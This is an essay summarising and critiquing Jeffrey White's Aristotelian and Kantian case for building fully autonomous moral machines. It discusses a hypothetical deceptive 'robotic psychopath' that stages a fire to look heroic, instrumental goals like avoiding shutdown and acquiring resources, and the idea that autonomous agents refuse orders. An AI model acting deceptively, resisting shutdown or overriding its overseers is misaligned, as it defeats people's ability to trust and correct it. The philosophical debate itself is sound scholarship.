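# Jeffrey White's "Autonomous reboot: Aristotle, autonomy and the ends of machine ethics"

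## The challenge to machine ethics that White set out to answer

"Autonomous reboot: Aristotle, autonomy and the ends of machine ethics" is an article by the philosopher Jeffrey White in the journal *AI & Society* (volume 37, 2022). White argues that machine ethics, the field that studies whether and how people can make machines act ethically, should aim at fully autonomous moral agents instead of tools that follow rules. He takes his notion of autonomy, or self-government, from Aristotle. White is replying to Ryan Tonkens, who argued in "A Challenge for Machine Ethics" (2009) that Immanuel Kant's ethics forbids building a machine that follows it. White calls this challenge "seemingly impossible" in his abstract.

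### White and his three texts

White has degrees in philosophy and chemistry. He taught philosophy at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, from 2010 to 2015, and at the University of Twente in the Netherlands from 2018 to 2020. His curriculum vitae also lists a doctoral dissertation on conscience and, since 2017, a visiting post in cognitive neurorobotics in Okinawa, where he works with the roboticist Jun Tani. In *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure Essential to Consciousness*, White and Tani (2017) treat robot experiments as a way to study the "dynamic structure" on which consciousness depends. White had already looked for a similar structure in ethics, one that underlies moral agency and that people and machines might share.

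The argument took about ten years to reach its published form. A forerunner, "Autonomy Rebuilt: Rethinking Traditional Ethics towards a Comprehensive Account of Autonomous Moral Agency", appeared in 2012 in *Natural Intelligence*, a magazine for neural network researchers. Lee (2012), announcing the issue, listed it as a review paper. Around 2014, at KAIST, White wrote a long manuscript, *Autonomous Reboot*, subtitled "the challenges of artificial moral agency and the ends of Machine Ethics". In 2017 he gave talks on the prospects for "fully autonomous (Kantian)" machines. The material then became two papers in *AI & Society*, both dated 2022, the article on Aristotle and a companion paper on Kant. The manuscript covers both topics. White's opponents stayed the same throughout, since the manuscript opens with Tonkens, James Moor, Anthony Beavers, Wendell Wallach and Thomas Powers, and all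 five are in the article's reference list on PhilArchive.

### Machines as moral agents

Machine ethics deals with how machines themselves behave, whereas computer ethics deals with how people use them. The central notion in machine ethics is the artificial moral agent (AMA), a machine that can act morally or immorally. Many machines have moral effects without being AMAs, so the field needs a way to distinguish them from AMAs. The most influential one, according to White's manuscript, came from Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College.

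The lowest level of Moor's scale is the ethical impact agent, any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. The examples in Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockey of Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations in its design, usually safety or security, like the cockpit device that warns a pilot of the approaching ground or the cash machine that pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethical features of many situations and work out what to do, even where principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. Full ethical agents can do all of that and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality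 (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the main example.

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) wanted machine ethicists to work on explicit agents, because full agents were a goal "too high at least for now" and implicit agents were too modest a goal. He also doubted that a robot needs free will to act ethically. On a common view, people need free will to overcome a weak or base nature, but an engineer could leave that nature out of a robot. Similarly, nobody says that a chess program cannot play championship chess because its moves are causally determined.

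In the manuscript White describes explicit agents as acting on "externally derived" principles. That is his addition. Moor allowed that a robot might acquire its ethics through the training of a neural network or through an evolutionary algorithm, and he held that explicit agents act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. White could answer that training is an outside source too. But he would have to argue for that, because on Kant's view an agent whose principles come from outside its own reason is not a moral agent at all, and the added phrase settles the point against Moor's robots in advance. (A smaller slip: the manuscript gives spam-bots as an example of implicit ethical agents. Moor's example was the "spam zombie", a computer that a virus has set to sending junk mail, and he classed it as an implicit *un*ethical agent.)

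### What Kant asks of a moral agent

Kant held that people act on maxims, personal principles such as "when I need money, I will promise to repay it whether or not I can". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a maxim can become an objective moral law if any rational being would assent to it and will it. The borrower's maxim fails because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them and a promise would no longer get anyone a loan.

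This test is one formula of the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral law. Another requires each agent to treat persons, itself included, never merely as means and always also as ends, meaning beings whose own purposes count. The word "merely" matters because a passenger does no wrong in using a taxi driver as a means of crossing town, so long as the passenger also respects the driver as someone who has agreed to the job.

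Kant called the ideal community of such agents the kingdom of ends. Every member both makes the moral law and obeys it. No such community exists. In a passage that White quotes in the manuscript, Kant describes it as an idea that people adopt to bring about something "which is not yet" but which their conduct can make real. White relies on the kingdom-of-ends version of the categorical imperative more than on the others, whereas Tonkens uses the two formulas above.

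An agent is autonomous in Kant's sense if it is governed by laws that come from its own reason. It is heteronomous if it is governed by something outside its reason, such as a programmer's rules or mere inclination. Roboticists use the word "autonomous" far more loosely. White quotes the neuroscientist Michael Arbib, for whom an autonomous machine has considerable control over its sensory inputs and some ability to choose actions by criteria that adapt. A robot vacuum cleaner might meet that definition and still be entirely heteronomous. White complains that machine ethicists use one notion of autonomy for people and another for their instruments, and he wants a single notion for both.

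### Tonkens's argument

Tonkens starts by demanding consistency from any ethic for machines. Engineers must be able to implement the ethic, and it must also permit them to build the machine in the first place. People in the field often asked whether an ethic could be implemented but, he complained, never whether it permitted building the machine. He applied both requirements to Kant's ethics, then one of the leading candidates. The manuscript quotes the resulting four-step argument at length.

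1. A Kantian moral agent must be rational and free. For Kant an action is moral only if it conforms to the categorical imperative, the agent does it from duty, and the agent has both of these qualities. Only a full ethical agent in Moor's sense will do.
2. A free agent can do wrong, and machine ethicists want machines that never do. On Tonkens's account their goal is an ethical robot, "not one who sometimes acts ethically", with rules that fix all its actions beforehand. He gives the case of a military robot that could not hold its fire after a sound order to shoot. Such a machine has no freedom, so it is no Kantian agent.
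3. Suppose engineers built a free one anyway. Their reasons for doing so would all concern human purposes, and so, Tonkens argues, they would be treating it merely as a means. To treat it as an end they would have to grant it dignity, respect and rights "akin to those of human beings", which he assumes machine ethicists do not want to do. They would also be hypocrites, since they would ask the machine to obey a law that forbade them to make it.
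4. The machine would know all this. Obliged to judge everything by the categorical imperative, it would judge its own creation wrong and come to see its existence as "something morally abhorrent". Tonkens calls this the worst case.

White reduces the argument to the dilemma that machine ethicists fail whether or not they make a truly moral machine. He sets aside the case in which they don't, since machines would then remain under human direction and pose no new moral problem, and means to defend building one.

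White accepts much of Tonkens's argument, including the claim that a Kantian machine must be able to act immorally. Beavers reaches the same view without relying on what machine ethicists want. In *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* he argues that the moral law can appear to an agent as an "ought" only if the agent is able to break it. A genuine moral robot would therefore have to be capable of wrongdoing, and he concludes that nobody can morally want that in a robot. Tonkens is less convincing about what machine ethicists want. Moor wrote that robots, like people, need not be perfect to be competent. Moor was allowing for error, however, and a machine can make errors without being free to choose wrongdoing.

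The third step looks more vulnerable to comparisons with ordinary life than Tonkens allows. Couples have children for their own reasons, such as company in old age, and whether they treat a child merely as a means depends on what they do after it is born. The fourth step needs the third and also assumes that the wrongness of making a thing passes to the thing made. Tonkens writes that the moral standing of the human action is "in some sense projected onto the very existence of the machine", and the argument depends heavily on what "in some sense" means. A child whose father lied in order to marry has no reason to find its own existence abhorrent. The second step's conflict between a maker's wish for guaranteed good conduct and an agent's freedom remains. White's eventual answer, that Kant's ethics permits and perhaps even requires such machines, does not remove that conflict, as he says in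 the manuscript.

### Beavers, Wallach and Powers

Tonkens asked whether machine ethicists may build a moral agent, while Beavers worried about what the attempt would do to morality. Beavers's *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* (2011) begins with how the meaning of "thinking" has narrowed. Researchers came to treat thinking as a kind of computation, and people now talk easily of smart phones and smart cars, but the notion no longer includes thoughtfulness, insight or wisdom. Morality could be narrowed in the same way. Other writers had already discussed judging artificial moral agents by a Moral Turing Test, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. If outward performance is the only criterion, conscience, duty and free will become unnecessary to morality, and all that remains to be known about any agent is its place in a chain of causes. White takes this idea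 of "ethical nihilism" from Beavers.

The threat would not arise if people applied a behavioural test to robots but kept judging one another by intentions, though White thinks the two are hard to keep separate. On White's reading, Beavers holds that the "hard problem" of machine ethics is to find an adequate moral theory before people stop looking for one, and that it can be solved by rearranging the landscape of traditional moral concepts until the engineering problems become soluble. White adopts the metaphor and calls his own method "landscaping".

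Wallach complained in 2010 that philosophers and cognitive scientists tend to focus on one mechanism of moral judgement, such as reasoning, sentiment, rules of thumb, intuition or an inborn moral grammar. He wrote that anyone building a working system soon finds that it needs many of these mechanisms and that nobody has a comprehensive model of how they combine. He had made a related point in Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, where he describes computers as testbeds for theories about ethics and decision-making. In the passages the manuscript quotes, Wallach describes the moral agent as an "integrated being" whose many considerations either merge into a "composite feeling" or conflict and so call for more reflection.

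White finds this portrait "decidedly Kantian", which is a stretch. Kant located moral authority in reason, and a feeling that emerges from many cognitive mechanisms sounds more like psychology than the moral law. Wallach also didn't think that a machine must copy human faculties to respond well to moral situations. White adopts Wallach's demand for a comprehensive account and makes it stricter by requiring a single account to cover both human and artificial agents.

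Powers thought the field could proceed without any such account. In *Adaptation of Programmed Constraints* (2011), he proposes that engineers program ethical constraints into computers and adapt them step by step as the machines gain new abilities that bear on morality. This allows progress while knowledge of both ethics and engineering is limited, and it lets engineers avoid the larger questions about machine intelligence and autonomy. His concern is that the acts are right, whether a machine or a human performs them. The manuscript quotes him comparing engineers to new parents, who "muddle through" and learn from experience.

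White turns Powers's comparison with parenting against him. He argues that parents may muddle through when a baby is unexpected, but engineers plan their machines, and people hold parents answerable for how they raise a child. He adds in a footnote that early technologies may limit what later refinements can achieve, so a poor start could become permanent. The footnote is the better objection because it raises a practical problem for Powers, since gradual correction works only while the earlier steps can still be corrected. But White gives no example of a design choice that has closed off later ones, and without one Powers can reply that waiting for a complete moral theory has drawbacks too.

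### The options White saw

In the manuscript's abstract, White draws three options from these positions. Machine ethicists can reinterpret traditional ethics so that it yields one comprehensive account of moral agency for natural and artificial agents, muddle through regardless, or give up on the possibility.

The list omits Tonkens's own conclusion, that machine ethicists should look for a different ethic to implement, one that does not forbid the project. Sanwoolu has since defended a more modest use of Kant, in which an AI system can follow Kantian principles, with the universal-law formula as a test of the maxims that govern its actions, without being a moral agent in Kant's sense. Neither approach would have satisfied White, because he wanted to know what moral agency is, in people as much as in machines, and he doubted that a field could still be called ethics if it gave up the aims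 of traditional ethics. So he chose reinterpretation, aiming for Wallach's comprehensive account by way of Beavers's rearrangement of old concepts, and he began with Aristotle.

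## Aristotle's account of autonomy and its application to machines

White's reading of Aristotle starts from the word "autonomous", which combines the Greek for "self" and "law". In the manuscript, White writes that the Greeks first applied it to cities and states whose members lived by their own customs and took no laws from outside, so the "self" that governed itself was a group. He treats "person" in a similar way. The word goes back to *persona*, a character in a play, and a character has a part only in a plot with other characters. In his account, people are persons through the part they take in a common life, and someone entirely alone has no stake in a community's ends and is not a person.

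These word histories are weak evidence. *Persona* is Latin, so Aristotle never used it, and the Greeks applied "autonomous" to an individual quite early. In Sophocles's *Antigone*, the chorus calls Antigone autonomous, and she goes to her death for burying her brother against the ruler's orders. Chiodo's *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* (2021) starts from the same etymology, a "law" that is "self-given", and connects it with Kant's idea of what is essentially human. White needs an argument that people govern themselves only as members of a community, and he looks for it in Aristotle's *Politics*, mainly in Book I, chapter 2.

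### The political animal

Aristotle holds in that chapter that a thing's nature is its end, meaning what it is when fully developed. Households grow into villages and villages into cities, and people can live well only in a city, so the city is natural and the human being is a "political animal". Other animals can signal pleasure and pain, but people have speech, which lets them set out what is just and unjust. Aristotle adds that a thing's function and power define it. A dead body's hand is a hand in name only, because it can no longer do a hand's work.

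White applies this to persons, whose proper quality, he says, is "the administration of justice". People carry this out through a natural social instinct. He concludes that personhood depends on justice, so anyone who cannot administer it falls short of being a person. His example is Aristotle's "natural outcast", a "lover of war" who resembles an isolated piece in a board game.

White's quotations from Benjamin Jowett's translation are close to the text, but he joins sentences that Aristotle kept apart. Aristotle says that the administration of justice is the principle of order in political society. This is a claim about what holds a city together, but White turns it into a claim about the purpose of a human being. Aristotle discusses that purpose in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where the distinctively human activity is activity in accordance with reason. Groff and Symons explain in *Is AI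 Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* (2023) that this activity has two forms, contemplation and politics. White keeps only the political one. He also merges two kinds of people whom Aristotle distinguishes. The man who cannot live in society, or does not need to, is "a beast or a god", while the "most savage of animals" is a man without virtue, whether or not he lives alone. Aristotle also does not count people who are without a city by accident, such as castaways, as outcasts.

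Aristotle writes in the chapter about self-sufficiency, which a city can reach and an isolated individual cannot. He does not use the word "autonomous" there. He does hold that the whole is prior to the part and that a sense of justice sets human beings apart, so White's premises are Aristotelian, but the conclusion about autonomy is White's own. Morrison, in a university thesis, instead finds Aristotelian autonomy in the intellect of the individual, who can always choose not to act on what he or she knows.

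If White is right, self-direction is different from pursuing whatever goal one happens to have. White writes that autonomy comes from the functions and ends of the whole system and "not from the individual members". A selfish or psychopathic man who gets everything he wants is "deranged not autonomous". The same would be true of the machine that worries many people, which Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, describes as a superintelligence whose "self-generated goals" diverge radically from those of humankind. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* reaches a similar conclusion from deontology, the ethics of duty. It argues that ethics is a constraint internal to autonomy, so an agent without ethics is not fully autonomous. Neither definition makes such a machine safer. Aristotle thought the outcast dangerous because he keeps the weapons that intelligence and virtue were supposed to direct. White's definition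 does change the target for engineers, since making a machine more independent of people does not by itself make it more autonomous.

White's use of Aristotle raises the question of which community's ends count. Membership alone can't be enough for White, because a city may be unjust, and he makes contribution to justice the test. But Aristotle's city kept women and slaves out of its courts and offices, so if administering justice makes someone a person, they were not persons. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, explain that the "neo" in their title stands partly for correcting Aristotle's biases about women, children and slaves. White needs the same correction, and could make it by requiring only the capacity for justice. He also needs a place for outsiders. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, defend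 Aristotle's ethics as the best framework for AI, and a post about their project, Ethics in AI's *Why AI Needs Aristotle*, includes in morality what people owe to those outside their communities and to non-human beings. The manuscript's Aristotelian passage doesn't provide for outsiders, and White gets the wider community from Kant.

### Additions in the published article

In the manuscript, White cites Aristotle only from Jowett's translation of the *Politics*. The 2022 article has a much fuller reference list, which includes the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a volume of selections from Aristotle's other works, and several pieces of modern scholarship relevant to the weak points above. The list shows where White thought the argument needed support, though not how he used these sources.

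Christopher Mirus's paper on the roots of Aristotle's teleology examines the claim that a thing's nature is its end. Mirus places the end within a set of causes: the form that comes to be, the matter in which it comes to be, and the agent that produces it. The agent that produces a machine is an engineer, so this account makes it harder to avoid asking who imposed the machine's ends. Samuel Baker argues that Aristotle believed in absolute goodness, against scholars such as Richard Kraut, who allow only goodness of a kind (a good sculptor) and goodness for something (good for fish). White has reason to hope that Baker is right, because if all goodness were relative to a kind, a robot's good might have little to do with its neighbours' good.

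John Cooper's paper is about whether a person who has one virtue must have them all. Howard Curzer argues in his book that justice and friendship support each other in Aristotle, and that Aristotle's ethics is about becoming good as well as being good. Curzer's reading fits an account in which agents acquire autonomy by living with others. White also lists "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), in which G. E. M. Anscombe urged philosophers to put moral philosophy aside until they had an adequate philosophy of psychology. Her position resembles Wallach's demand for a comprehensive account of moral agency. But Anscombe also wanted to drop the moral "ought" if people could manage it, and Kant's ethics could hardly do without it, so her views fit poorly with White's plan to move from Aristotle to Kant.

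### The robot and the cat

To show what autonomy might look like in a machine, White imagines a robot cleaning a house on orders when a fire next door threatens the neighbours' cat. If the robot stops sweeping and rescues the cat, people will tend to call it autonomous. White thinks they would be right only if it acted out of "conscientious concern" for the cat. The goal it adopts in place of its owner's must also be good for others.

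White describes a competent rescue. The robot contacts the fire department, talks to witnesses, notices that the fire is some way from the cat, reaches through a window, and holds the cat until a suitable caretaker arrives. The cat comes easily because the robot has spent months or years on good terms with it, for example by letting it lick egg from the breakfast plates each morning before washing them. The robot does this without being ordered to, and it may be the most Aristotelian part of the example, although White does not connect it to Aristotle. For Aristotle, people become good through practice, and an act is fully virtuous only if it comes from a settled character, so sharing the plates is as good a sign of autonomy as the rescue.

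An onlooker who sees only the rescue cannot confirm any of this. Without the fire, a caring robot and an indifferent one might have swept the same floor in the same way. Worse, a cunning robot, which White calls the robotic psychopath, might start the fire itself to look like a hero, or stage a bombing to look like a victim. In a passage that Groff and Symons quote, Aristotle observes that people, too, can perform just acts without being just, out of ignorance or for some ulterior motive.

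More evidence would help. An investigator might catch the arsonist by learning more about its behaviour. It is harder to detect a machine that has always behaved well for the wrong reasons, because no finite record of behaviour can rule this out. White accepts that the same is true of human beings. His remedy, later in the manuscript, is to look inside the machine. Engineers would build an artificial conscience that compares possible actions with an ideal, and a light on the robot would turn from blue to red as the robot considered worse actions. But people could trust the light only if they had reason to think it tracked the robot's conscience, and some of the evidence for that would have to come from the robot's behaviour.

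Obedience is just as hard to interpret. White says that a large part of autonomy is declining to do things. A robot that thinks of setting the house on fire to get rid of a bothersome cat must be able to reject the idea. It must also be able to refuse other people's ideas, because an agent that could only hand over control would be a tool. Yet autonomous agents often do as others tell them, and rightly. They hand over control for a while as members of a team or a family, which White takes to be an exercise of autonomy. An agent that could never do this could not take part in a common undertaking, and on White's account it would then have no community through which it could be autonomous.

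A robot that sweeps the floor on request may be exercising its autonomy or may have none, depending on what it would have done if the order had been unjust. White objects to military robots that treat refusal as a malfunction because their designers have removed the capacity that would give obedience moral worth.

### Imposed ends

Aristotle himself might have objected from the start to applying his account to machines. In *Physics* II.1 he says that natural things have within them a source of motion and rest, and that artefacts, considered as artefacts, have none. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, but its end, to be slept on, came from the carpenter. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies the distinction to advanced AI systems, which he describes as complex artefacts. Their makers and users impose ends on them through design, training and deployment,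 even when the systems have feedback loops that modify themselves. These ends may conflict, since a company, an engineer and a user can each impose a different one.

Fourie writes about instrumental goals, not about White. These are goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that are useful for reaching many other goals. He explains them by Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary for a certain end to come about. A house requires bricks and beams, although bricks have no tendency of their own to form a house. Likewise, if people train a system to plan far ahead and put it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources even though no designer asked for that. Other unplanned behaviour is accidental. Aristotle's example of an accident is a man who goes to market for some other purpose and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

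Fourie's account supplies two explanations for the cat's rescue in which the robot has only imposed ends, although an unscripted act looks like a sign that it has ends of its own. A robot that engineers have trained to keep a household content might save the cat because the cat's death would upset people. Or the training and the circumstances of the fire might have combined in a way that nobody foresaw.

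White's reply is that Aristotle's criterion concerns where a thing's changes begin, and a machine might come to organise itself. He draws on Kant's idea of an organism as a "natural purpose", whose organs produce one another, and on the biological theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which describes how a living cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. A machine that produced and maintained itself like this would more plausibly have an inner source of change than a bed does. But White doesn't keep to this requirement. He says that the mode of embodiment is "beside the point" and looks for a logic common to everything that moves towards a stable state, down to the chlorine ion that is "hungry" for electrons. This counts far too many things as having ends. If an ion qualifies then so does a bed, and Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts is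 lost.

White could make a stronger argument from his reading of the *Politics*. No one's ends come entirely from within. On Aristotle's account, nature implants the social instinct, and a city's laws and customs exist before any particular citizen. If people are nevertheless autonomous as members of a city, an end that comes from outside can become a member's own, and training does not disqualify a machine from autonomy. An Aristotelian would answer that a good upbringing completes something towards which the child already tends, whereas silicon has no natural tendency towards what engineers train it to do. White would then have to say when a machine has made an imposed end its own. The obvious test is whether it can refuse an order for the sake of that end, though Fourie could argue that an earlier imposed end made the refusal necessary too.

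### Making and acting

Sison and Redín argue more directly that a machine cannot be a moral agent. For Aristotle, a voluntary action begins in an agent who wants something and knows what they are doing. A machine has no desires of its own, and it can select only the means to a goal set by the people who wrote its algorithm. Sison and Redín conclude that its operations are closer to what Aristotle called involuntary actions, which happen through outside force or ignorance.

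Sison and Redín then use Aristotle's distinction between production (*poiesis*) and action (*praxis*). Production aims at something separate from the producer, as carpentry aims at a chair, and people can judge the chair without asking about the carpenter's motives. Action has its end in itself, and people judge a gift partly by whether the giver was generous or wanted publicity. On this view, machines only produce. A cleaning robot is good if the floor is clean, but people can't infer anything about its character from that. Sison and Redín set aside Kantian defences of artificial moral agents, including White's, so they do not consider whether his cat rescuer is producing something or acting.

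White could say that the rescue might be either production or action. It produces a live cat, but a rescuer who is concerned for the cat also does something worth doing for its own sake. The almsgiving example is similar, since the same movements express generosity in one person and vanity in another. Classing everything a machine does as production therefore assumes that the machine has no intentions, and the distinction adds nothing to the earlier argument about voluntary action.

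That argument is weaker than it looks, because it sets a stricter standard for machines than Aristotle sets for people. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people deliberate about what promotes their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Sison and Redín themselves treat flourishing, the final end of human life, as axiomatic. A machine that cannot choose its ultimate goal is in that respect no worse off than a doctor. But it does lack something if it neither wishes for the goal nor understands why the goal is good, and White would have to show that a machine could do both.

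Sison and Redín waver on whether any machine could be a moral agent. They write that they "would not hesitate" to recognise full ethical agents, the top level of Moor's scale, if any existed. Later they claim that machines cannot become moral agents at all, because consciousness, intention and free will belong together in a living human being. Here they rely on the soul, which they admit is "empirically unverifiable". White says that requiring anything like a natural birth is "beginning to look like prejudice". A better Aristotelian argument is that living things have needs and therefore something at stake. White partly agrees, since he thinks moral agency requires a tension between duty and material inclination. He adds that such inclinations need not be human, but a machine would still need to have some.

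### Practical wisdom

Groff and Symons assume for the sake of argument that engineers could train a system to respond as someone with good habits would. Aristotle called this natural virtue, and Groff and Symons call it the morality of a "nice teenager". Full virtue also requires practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what to do in a particular situation, including when to break a rule and what to do instead. They argue that no list of rules, however long, can replace it. The only rule that covers every case is to do what the wise person would do, which is of little use to a programmer.

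They think that training fails too, because hard cases require ranking conflicting values. In one example, a person has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day and then gets the chance to hear a favourite band in another town. A teenager insists that promises must be kept, while a wise adult might see that breaking this one is forgivable. In medicine, respect for a patient can conflict with fairness to everyone else. Engineers could train a system on examples of both principles, but it would then need more training to learn which to apply, and perhaps still more to rank what it had learned.

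White's cat example does not test for practical wisdom, because a nice teenager without it would also stop sweeping to save the cat. The robot's careful choice of window shows only skill in finding means, which Aristotle called cleverness and distinguished from wisdom. A more demanding example would leave the robot in charge of a sleeping child while the house next door burned. Cooper's question about the unity of the virtues makes the problem worse, since Groff and Symons note that, for Aristotle, practical wisdom gives a person all the virtues together. On this view, a robot that was kind but not wise would not be kind in the full sense.

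White can agree with Groff and Symons about rules. He accepts in the manuscript that nobody could build in knowledge of what is good or bad in every conceivable situation, and he wants machines to have the structure of a moral agent instead of a list of instructions. He can reply to their point about training that the regress threatens people too, since wise adults were once teenagers and something taught them which principle matters more in which case. Groff and Symons answer that adults have cultivated a rational power, which by definition is not a matter of regular sequences. But they also say that artefacts can have powers, so they need a further reason why no artefact could have this one. Their main illustration is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022 that followed 19 rules and could not decide between them when they conflicted. One early system is weak evidence for a limit on all machines,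 so their argument depends mainly on how they define the rational power.

Groff and Symons concede that little of their argument would be conclusive for a Kantian, whose theory does not need the distinction between the nice teenager and the wise adult. White could therefore escape the objection by relying on Kant alone, but he would have to give up practical wisdom as a requirement for moral agency.

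## The argument for building autonomous agents instead of tools

The "ends" in White's title are purposes, but "end" can also mean a finish. White uses both meanings in the manuscript, writing that if obedient military machines are the goal of ethics, then ethics is over. Aristotle held that a thing's nature is its end, and White applies this to machine ethics by asking what the field is for. The title of the 2022 article still refers to this question, but the steps below come from the manuscript.

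### What the field is for

White does not number his steps. In order, they are:

1. Anything, including an academic field, draws its worth at least partly from the ends it brings about.
2. Machine ethics, as Tonkens describes it, produces rule-bound tools for human purposes, and war is one of those purposes.
3. Traditional ethics does not support these ends. Kant wanted perpetual peace and a community of self-governing agents.
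4. Without that support, the field has a doubtful claim to the name "ethics", and its members to the name "ethicists".
5. Traditional ethics does support the making of autonomous agents. Moral education exists for that purpose, and it should not matter what kind of body the agent has.
6. Machine ethics should therefore aim at machines that hold moral ends as their own.

The first step claims little, and most people would grant it. The next two are more doubtful. Moor's cockpit warning device is a rule-bound tool whose end is to keep the passengers alive, and no ethical tradition objects to that end. White's argument relies mostly on the example of weapons, and without it step 3 has little support.

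White also objects, on grounds that do not depend on weapons, that if machine ethicists want only tools, their subject "may as well be called the 'Ethics of Hammers'". A carpenter can use a hammer well or badly, but the ethics concerns only the carpenter. This is a fair point about what the field studies, but machine ethicists could accept a humbler name and still do useful work.

Step 6 also does not follow from step 5. Parents ought to educate the children they have, but that does not mean they ought to have more. Likewise, raising people to be autonomous can be good without anyone being obliged to make a new kind of agent. White needs a further reason for making one, and he looks for it in Kant.

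### One sense of autonomy or two

Step 6 also assumes that "autonomous" means the same for machines as for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that do not result from manipulation. Arbib's definition for machines is much less demanding. White points out that, in Arbib's account, people can find their own path in life, while a machine has no such path because someone else determines what it does and what becomes of it. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, makes a similar distinction. As White reads him, observers merely ascribe autonomy to robots, whereas living things really have it because they organise themselves.

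White asks what would follow if machines came to organise themselves in the relevant ways. Using two definitions of autonomy lets people avoid this question, because anything a machine did would count as the lesser kind, which White describes as belonging to "means to distinctly human ends". So the two definitions already class machines as tools, which is the point in dispute.

That is a good objection to settling the matter by definition, but a weaker one to the way engineers talk, since a farmer can call a driverless tractor autonomous without confusing anyone. Harm comes when people switch from one sense to the other, for instance by saying that an autonomous weapon "decided" to fire and so excusing the officer who sent it.

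White applies the single standard too broadly in a footnote. He says that Tonkens is not acting autonomously when he denies machines moral status, because Tonkens relies on another scholar's reading of Kant. If following a good commentator made a person heteronomous, no student of Kant could be autonomous. White's account does not support the remark either, since it allows agents to hand over control freely.

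### Arkin's governor

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armed robots could behave better in battle than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to be perfect. He compares them with the US troops in Iraq surveyed by the Army's Surgeon General in 2006. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot would not get angry, and because it would not need to protect itself, it could hold its fire when it was unsure of a target.

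Arkin's laboratory designed a software component for this purpose, called an "ethical governor" after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. (White calls it a "moral governor".) The governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapons. It holds lists of prohibitions, drawn largely from the laws of war, and obligations, drawn from the mission's orders. It blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition or that no obligation calls for. If an attack passes, the governor looks for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians within a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.

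In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral and the governor blocked the attack, because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a way to bomb the convoy that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

White calls the phrase "moral governor" "at least oxymoronic". A robot that takes its rules from such a device is heteronomous. The cemetery case supports his view. The drone spared the mourners because their location matched one on a list, not out of respect for them. The same rule would not have stopped the attack if the funeral had been in an open field.

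But the governor did stop the attack, which White's discussion barely acknowledges. He adopts Tonkens's picture of a killer robot that cannot hold its fire, although Arkin designed his machine to be able to refuse. Arkin's machine differs from the one White wants in the source of its reasons for refusing, and that difference matters to a mourner only in a case the rule writers did not foresee.

White's other objection is to what such weapons do to the people who use them. Kant advised people to seek out the poor and the imprisoned to feel for them, while a remote machine spares its users the nightmares and the shame. White calls this "Killing without consequences". Arkin counts the robot's lack of emotion as an advantage, but he means fear and anger, and in the survey angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians. White is concerned with remorse, which comes too late for the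 victim but might make people slower to start the next war. Neither offers evidence of that effect, although Arkin shares some of the worry and writes of "numbed killing" by drone operators on the other side of the world.

Arkin is also a bigger problem for step 3 than White acknowledges. Arkin wants fewer civilian deaths, and he appeals to the Geneva Conventions and the just war tradition, which has been part of traditional ethics for centuries. White would reply that war is unjust in itself, "being the inverse of justice", so fighting it more lawfully is not a moral end. That position is close to pacifism, and White asserts it without argument.

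In the manuscript, White quotes Arkin, author of *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, as writing that commanders must define the mission for the "autonomous agent", whether that is a human soldier or a robot. This applies a single sense of autonomy to people and machines, as White asked, but it brings soldiers down to the level of the robots. White answers in a footnote that soldiers never fully give up their conscience, as their suffering after a war shows. So he must also require that the single standard be the higher one.

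### The answer to Tonkens

White answers Tonkens mainly in the companion paper, where he argues that an engineer who makes a Kantian machine does not violate the categorical imperative, and that such a machine is a necessary goal for the field. The manuscript shows how he reached these conclusions.

Tonkens describes Kant's moral agent as rational and free. White finds this "anemic" because it leaves out the community. He models the autonomous agent on a monarch who makes the law and answers to no outside authority, but who is also the lowest subject in the kingdom of ends. A good monarch's interests are the same as the kingdom's, so an agent is autonomous when it takes the ends of all rational beings as its own and acts to make their community real. Kant grounds dignity in this capacity to make moral law and extends it to every "intelligent nature", so the account isn't restricted to human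 beings.

This gives a machine that qualifies a place in the kingdom. But Tonkens objected that the engineers would be using the machine merely as a means. White answers by appealing to conscience, which he calls "arguably the core" of Kant's theory. An agent uses conscience to judge what it has done and what it is about to do, and Kant writes that a person who has followed it has done all that anyone can demand. White concludes that the objection fails if engineers make the machine in good conscience and then leave it free to cultivate a conscience of its own.

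The argument depends mostly on the second condition. Sincere people can exploit others, so a maker's clear conscience proves little, whereas a machine that is free to develop its own conscience is at least not *merely* a means. How people treat the machine after making it is what counts, as it is with a child. White's emphasis on conscience is also odd as an account of Kant. In the passages he quotes, conscience acquits or condemns like a judge, who needs a law to apply, and for Kant that law comes from reason.

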